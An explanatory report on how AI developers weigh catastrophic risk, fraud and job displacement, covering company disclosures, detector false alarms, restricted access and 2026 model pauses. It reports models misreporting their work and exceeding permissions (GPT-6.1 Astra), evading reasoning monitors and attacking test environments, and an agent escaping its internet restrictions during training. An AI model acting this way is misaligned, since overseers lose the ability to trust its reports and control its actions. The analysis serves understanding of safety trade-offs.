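Companies' public documents give a very different impression of which risks matter. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) examined documents from 200 large listed companies, made up of the 100 largest in the world by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers looked for any statement that recognised one of the 24 risks, whether or not the company said what it was doing about that risk.

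| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 29% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% |
| Misalignment | 2% |

Almost a third of these companies acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Across all the risks in the comparison, there was no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it (correlation –0.16, 95% confidence interval –0.54 to 0.28).

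Companies seem to acknowledge the risks that could cost them money. In sectors that the experts judged extremely vulnerable to fraud, 49% of the largest companies mentioned it, compared with 14% in moderately vulnerable sectors. For inequality and unemployment, the figures were 5% and 2%. This makes commercial sense because a bank can lose money to scammers but may save money by employing fewer people.

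The 3% figure for unemployment probably understates how often companies discuss AI's effects on work, because a quarter of the largest companies acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, which is the Risk Repository's other category for lost work.

The companies may have sound priorities despite the mismatch with the experts' ranking, because the experts judged the danger to the whole world, whereas an annual report is mainly about one business. A supermarket, for example, has little reason to discuss misalignment. The mismatch is harder to excuse among the 13 of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, that develop general-purpose models. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

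The study covered only companies listed on a stock exchange, so it left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This is a serious gap in the evidence on how leading developers rank harms, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents about catastrophic risk. Including them would have raised the figures for dangerous capabilities and misalignment among developers, but would have had little effect on the overall results for large companies.

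Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what companies do. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the measure was for. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded this study and the Delphi study and reviewed their designs, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

### What ratings of single incidents miss

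Records of past incidents are another possible basis for a ranking, besides experts' beliefs and companies' statements. The AI Incident Tracker, another MIT project, classifies reported incidents and rates the severity of the harm. But the people who run it caution that ratings of single incidents do not capture labour displacement.

Suppose the 200,000 displaced workers in the worked example came from 400 companies that each cut 500 jobs. Each company's cuts would cause a loss of $20 million, which counts as substantial on the Delphi study's scale. Together, the cuts would cause a loss of $8 billion, which counts as severe. Most of them might never appear in a database, because a company that quietly stops hiring doesn't create an incident to report.

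Adding the cases together changes the rating for fraud even more. A theft of $2,000 is negligible on this scale, but 2 million such thefts add up to $4 billion, which is severe. A database would probably include the most dramatic cases, such as a scammer using a cloned voice to trick a company into sending millions of dollars, and miss most of the smaller ones.

A ranking based only on past incidents would put catastrophic risk last until a catastrophe happened. Smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into real systems, can serve as warnings, but someone still has to judge how close they came to something much worse.

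Incident records are most useful for following one type of harm over time. If reports of voice-cloning fraud doubled in a year while reporting habits stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the problem was growing. But the records couldn't show whether voice-cloning fraud was worse than job displacement.

### Building a probability from its parts

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of accidents that have rarely or never happened. At a nuclear power plant, for example, they list the failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimate the chance of each from records of pumps, valves and power supplies, and combine these estimates into a probability of a meltdown.

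A developer could try the same for the catastrophe in the worked example. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable group tries to use the model for a mass attack this year, a 10% chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that the attack then works. Multiplying these gives the original 0.1%.

Breaking the estimate into parts is more useful than making a single guess because people can challenge each part. A biologist might think 5% is too high, while a security expert might think 10% is too low. The breakdown also shows what the developer can influence. The developer can't do much about how many people want to commit mass murder, but halving the chance of getting past the safeguards would halve the overall probability.

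The method can also show how uncertain the answer is. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the overall probability could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%. Those extremes require all three errors to be in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. But even a narrower range of 0.015% to 0.67% would include 0.24%, the point at which catastrophe overtakes fraud, so the developer still would not know which harm to rank first.

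Better data would narrow the range, but most of it doesn't exist. People who plan mass attacks keep their plans secret, so nobody has a reliable count of attempts. Developers can hire people to attack their safeguards, but those testers may be less persistent or more skilled than a real terrorist group. Laboratory trials use easier tasks than a real attack would involve and go out of date as models improve, whereas engineers may have decades of records for the same type of valve. As with Anthropic's claims about misalignment, multiplying the separate estimates could also badly underestimate the risk if the safeguards tended to fail together.

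The data are better for fraud because banks and police see many cases and can check their estimates against what happens next. The method suits job displacement least because there is no single accident to trace back to its causes. A developer would need an economic model for job displacement, and would then have to combine the two kinds of estimate to rank the harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

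Some critics worry that focusing on existential risk draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, covered its immediate effects on society, or covered its benefits.

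Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms. They were also much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which any added worry about extinction reduces worry about something else.

The experiments can't rule out slower effects, because reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. A newspaper with room for one article about AI may have to choose between the risk of extinction and a local scam. Legislators also have limited time, and might pass a law on catastrophic risk and decide that AI needs no further legislation.

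People can become more worried about extinction and stay just as worried about fraud, but a developer has a limited number of staff to divide between the two. If a company with 20 safety engineers moves five of them from scam detection to biological safeguards, five fewer people work on fraud, even if the public is as concerned about it as before.

Attention to catastrophe could also increase the total safety budget. If the same company hired ten more engineers because of public concern about pathogens, the scam team could stay the same size or even benefit from some of their work. Whether work on catastrophic risk takes resources away from other harms therefore depends on whether the company would otherwise have spent the money on preventing fraud or on something else, such as making the model more capable.

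To test whether concern about catastrophic risk distracts a developer from fraud, researchers would need to know how many staff, how much computing power and how many weeks of delay it devotes to each harm, and how those amounts change after public attention shifts. A survey of the public can't provide this information. The worry about distraction would look misplaced for a company whose fraud team kept its staff while spending on biological safeguards rose, but it would have strong support if the team shrank each time a new catastrophic risk made the news.

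## Trade-offs between safeguards, access and timing

A safeguard against one harm often affects the others. If a developer checks the identity of its business customers, the model becomes less useful to both terrorists and scammers, but an insurer that plans to replace its claims handlers will pass the same checks.

### Safeguards that help each other and safeguards that conflict

The table shows the likely direction of each effect.

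| Safeguard | Catastrophe | Fraud | Job displacement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Reduces misuse | Reduces misuse, except by criminals with stolen identities | No effect | Privacy |
| Monitoring | Reduces misuse and loss of control | Reduces repeated scams | No direct effect, but supplies data | Privacy and computing power |
| Staged access | Gives defenders time | Keeps early versions from most criminals | May delay it slightly | Later benefits for most people |
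| Training a model to stay within its instructions | Reduces loss of control | Little effect on human fraudsters | May increase it | The model may give up too easily |

The last row contains a conflict. If a model reliably stays within its instructions, an employer can leave it to work alone and so needs fewer people to supervise it.

Identity checks can also create a new fraud risk. A developer may collect passport copies and company records, which a fraudster could use to impersonate customers. The developer can delete the documents after each check, but then it may not recognise a banned customer who comes back.

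Some safeguards partly defeat their own purpose. A hospital's security team needs to know whether criminals could exploit a flaw before deciding what to repair first, and a criminal may ask the model the same question. Refusing both stops this criminal but leaves the flaw unrepaired, so another criminal could exploit it.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer handles 100 million conversations a day. In 10,000 of them the user is committing fraud, and in one the user wants help with a catastrophic attack. The developer has a detector for each harm, and each detector catches 90% of the conversations involving that harm and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

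| | Fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations to find | 10,000 | 1 |
| True alerts | 9,000 | 0.9 on average, and never more than 1 |
| False alarms | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| Chance that an alert is genuine | 1 in 12 | 1 in 111,000 |

The fraud and catastrophe detectors are equally accurate, but fraud is 10,000 times as common, so better detectors would help with fraud much sooner. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, almost half of the fraud alerts would be genuine, compared with about 1 in 11,000 of the catastrophe alerts.

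Blocking suits the catastrophic request better than the fraudulent one. The developer would refuse about 100,000 legitimate requests a day to stop one dangerous one, but most of those users would only lose an answer, while the dangerous request might contribute to thousands of deaths. For fraud, the developer would refuse only 11 legitimate requests for each fraudulent one, but each block would achieve much less because the scammer can reword the message or write it by hand.

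A determined attacker can reword a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting past the detector, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeded. The developer therefore also needs to notice when someone keeps setting off the detector.

Human review is expensive for both harms but more productive for fraud. At five minutes per alert, the fraud alerts would require about 1,135 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, each of whom would find about eight fraudulent conversations a day. The catastrophe alerts would require about 1,040 reviewers. Each would find a genuine case about once every five years, and most would probably stop paying attention long before then.

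A second automated check that kept 90% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones would cut catastrophe alerts to about 1,000 a day, which about ten reviewers could handle. The two checks together would catch only 81% of dangerous requests, so the developer should still block everything the first check flags and use the second to decide which alerts people review.

**Account bans** suit fraud because scammers attempt it repeatedly. Suppose 100 scammers are responsible for the 10,000 fraudulent conversations, and every user, honest or not, has 100 conversations a day. A scammer would set off about 90 alerts a day, and an honest user about one every ten days. If the developer banned every account with at least five alerts in a day, it would ban practically all the scammers and only about one honest user every two weeks.

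That result depends on false alarms being unrelated to one another, which is optimistic. A debt-collection agency writes similar messages all day and might set off the detector every time, so someone should review an account before banning it.

The same rule would miss a person who asks only once for help causing a catastrophe. If the developer banned accounts after a single alert, it would usually catch that person, but it would also ban about 95,000 honest customers on the first day.

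Developers have options between doing nothing and banning a user. OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Anthropic says its enforcement ranges from modifying prompts to blocking accounts.

### What monitoring costs honest users

In the example, people reviewing fraud alerts would read more than 36 million innocent conversations a year. Some would contain medical questions, salary details or a company's unpublished plans.

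Monitoring may also require the developer to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers who use its Mythos models must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. If a developer did this for all 100 million daily conversations, it would store three billion at any time, and anyone who stole them could use them for fraud. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on conversations stored in the customer's own systems.

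False alarms also affect some users much more than others. If all 100,000 false catastrophe alerts came from the one million daily conversations about biology, the developer would refuse one biology request in ten. Novelists would be unaffected, but a vaccine researcher might switch to another company's model.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long-running agents. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review it and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops, which could be a serious problem for a company that runs payroll overnight.

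Developers can sometimes ease the trade-off between blocking unsafe requests and allowing harmless ones by training a better model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in tests of difficult requests, Astra handled unsafe requests better than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Developers still have to decide how many mistaken refusals to accept.

### Who benefits from restricted access

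Restricting access to a small group reduces misuse without requiring a detector that can recognise every dangerous request. It also gives that group an advantage.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the launch partners that first got Mythos Preview, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic and AWS gave priority to organisations whose software affects hundreds of millions of people, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

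Giving early access to those who maintain widely used software is sensible, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. But JPMorganChase could use the model to search its own systems for flaws, while small banks had to wait for access.

Economic gains could become even more concentrated if the firms given access to a restricted model could use it for any purpose. Suppose two accounting firms each charge $1,000 for an audit, and one gets a powerful model six months early and cuts its price to $800. The other firm may lose customers and lay off staff even though it has never used the model. Restricting access would then have moved some of the job losses to a different firm instead of preventing them.

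Anthropic limited this problem by allowing partners to use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity. It has since released Fable generally and limited Mythos to vetted organisations, which restricts certain abilities instead of the whole model.

This spreads the economic gains more widely but does not slow job displacement. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1. On a test of business workflows, the score rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. Both results are with the safeguards on, so the model kept much of its commercially useful ability despite the restrictions.

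### What a delay buys

Delaying a model's release reduces catastrophic risk only if defenders use the time to repair software or the developer uses it to strengthen safeguards. Otherwise, the delay postpones the same risk by a few weeks.

Suppose a new model would save 1,000 lives a year by helping doctors diagnose illnesses earlier. Delaying its release by six weeks would then lead to about 115 deaths that the model could have prevented. If the model also had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that killed a million people, the delay would have to reduce that chance to about 0.088% to save as many lives, on average, as were lost by waiting. The developer would need to cut the risk by a little over a tenth, which seems achievable if it knows what to fix.

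Workers get less from a short delay in a model's release. Someone on $40,000 a year who keeps her job for six more weeks earns about $4,600, but six weeks is too short to train for most other occupations. Scammers can keep using existing models during the delay.

If a rival releases an equally capable model while a developer delays its own, the delay may mainly help the rival gain customers. Delay is most useful when the developer is ahead or its competitors agree to wait too.

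### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest case because the developer cannot withdraw access later. The developer cannot ban scammers who run the model on their own computers or see what they write, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has an unnoticed ability that would add 0.2 successful attacks a year. If the developer offers the model only through its own service and withdraws it after a month, the expected number of extra attacks is about 0.0017. If it publishes the weights and attackers use them for five years, the expected number is 0.1, or 60 times as many.

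The real difference might be smaller, because defenders will improve over those five years and attackers may switch to newer models. It would also be much smaller if someone else had already published a similar model. But the developer has to make an irreversible decision when it knows least about how people will use the model.

Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company, a small bank can look for flaws without anyone's permission, and a firm in a poor country may pay much less than it would for a commercial service. This makes the economic gains less likely to go only to a few chosen partners. The effect on job displacement is mixed, because open weights help small firms compete but also make it cheaper for every employer to automate work.

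Companies disagree about these trade-offs. The AI Daily Brief reported that nearly every major technology company signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign. Commercial interests may explain some of the disagreement, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

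Theft can have much the same effect as publication, so every safeguard that relies on controlling access also depends on keeping the weights secure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview began with concerns about using the model internally. Early in training, staff saw signs that it would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour alignment review before making a model widely available to employees. The model passed, and employees began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

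Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. In the system card of 7 April, Anthropic says it decided against a general release largely because of these abilities, which could help attackers as much as defenders. The card doesn't name the people who made the decision.

According to a footnote in the card, the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic also judged that catastrophic risks remained low. The company therefore withheld its most capable model because of a harm for which it had no formal threshold. It could in principle do the same for fraud or job displacement, so the lack of thresholds can't fully explain why those harms haven't stopped a release.

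Software developer Simon Willison, who did not have access, thought that the security risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic said it hoped to make models of this class widely available later and planned to first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra followed from its formal rules. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. The company announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

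OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September. It cited the dangers of criminals using Astra for cyberattacks and of Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company had said that it would work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing, but OpenAI itself made the final decision that the safeguards were good enough.

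OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It released the rest of the model in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme came first, and that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow within days. Even that short wait annoyed customers, and according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, Sam Altman apologised.

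The evidence on Astra's behaviour was mixed. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found in its simulations that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI also relied partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning. It found that Astra had more control over that reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to, which made the monitoring less dependable.

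These restrictions did not slow Astra's use in offices. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was restricting some of the model's abilities while promoting others that could replace office workers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026, shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in interviews, and press reports attribute the decision to the company as a whole.

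GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more likely to exceed its permissions. Both are problems of misalignment rather than fraud. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within its limits and making it persistent enough to finish difficult work. For example, an agent may lack the password to open a supplier's invoice. A lazy agent gives up, an overly persistent one might search a colleague's files for the password, and a good one asks for help. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on permissions and on what it told users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over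 safety concerns*).

This time OpenAI withheld the whole model from the public instead of restricting some of its abilities. A filter that can block questions about hacking can't easily remove a tendency that might appear in any task. OpenAI's other products continued, and the company had released two more GPT-6 models the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

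The decision may also have delayed some job losses. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* says the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at completing demanding tasks without human help. But that ability was a reason to release the model, and OpenAI gave no sign that the effect on workers counted against doing so.

### Did fraud or job loss justify any pause?

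The three decisions were part of a longer series of pauses and delays. In June, the US government kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline because its cyber safeguards could be bypassed. *AI #173*, written on the seventh day, argued that Anthropic could not fix the problem in the way the government wanted, because the knowledge a model needs to write secure code includes how to attack it.

In September, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training. Mint reports that a monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. That seems much slower than OpenAI's own 30-minute rule allows, which suggests that a good detector is of limited use if people respond slowly. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and some uses of its most capable models until it had better precautions.

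On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a particular incident.

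| 2026 | What stopped or slowed | Main reason given | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | General release of Mythos Preview | Cyberattacks | Anthropic |
| June | Access to Fable 5 | Cyber safeguards | US government |
| August | Some frontier training | Security and control of models | OpenAI |
| August–September | Parts of Astra's development and release | Cyber misuse and unauthorised actions | OpenAI |
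| September | Training and some uses of the most capable models | An agent that got around its restrictions | OpenAI |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Dishonesty and exceeding permissions | OpenAI |
| November | Next model's pretraining and new general releases | Alignment and security of the weights | Anthropic |

Neither fraud nor job displacement was a stated reason for any of these decisions, and by early December no comparable public decision seems to have been based on either harm. A developer may have delayed a voice-cloning tool or an office agent because of one of these harms without saying so, since companies don't announce every product change.

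The companies' policy proposals also treat catastrophic risk and job displacement differently. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. For economic disruption, Anthropic proposed measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has said automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but OpenAI presented this as a view about society, not a condition for releasing a model.

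### Staff, computing power and competition

According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and security work during the November delay. They had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running the models). Their new work did not concern fraud prevention or research on jobs, though better security could reduce fraud indirectly by making it harder for criminals to steal a model or customers' data.

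OpenAI's August pause was narrower. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, although OpenAI said its new safeguards had "incurred great cost". Because monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, a company that could handle 120 million unmonitored conversations a day could handle only 100 million monitored ones. It would have to buy more chips, serve fewer customers or do less research.

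Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop future ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a wait of perhaps nine months. Two weeks may be enough to run more tests, but it will do little to slow AI research overall.

Competition makes longer delays difficult. Suppose each of two developers gets 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 point and its rival gets 4. Each developer gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition whose signatories, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the same argument, saying that no company could risk slowing down alone.

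Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down but not stopping. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. Investors may add to the pressure, because Anthropic went public only 11 days before it announced the delay. Critics have accused the company of proposing strict rules to protect its own position, and smaller rivals might struggle to pay for the same tests and monitoring.

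Yet OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work without waiting for everyone else. Semafor suggests that OpenAI may have done so because safety is part of the product. If a developer that raced lost 2 points because customers stopped trusting its models, it would do better to slow down whether or not its rival did. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who was less optimistic and said that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause.

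Developers have the strongest commercial reason for caution when the harm falls on customers. GPT-6.1 Astra might have misled its paying customers, and a model that breaks into other companies' systems could cost its developer a great deal in lawsuits and lost business. A scam victim usually isn't the developer's customer, so the developer loses less when its model helps a scammer, unless regulators or the press get involved. Developers have a commercial incentive to allow job displacement, because an insurer that has replaced its claims department with a model will probably renew its contract.
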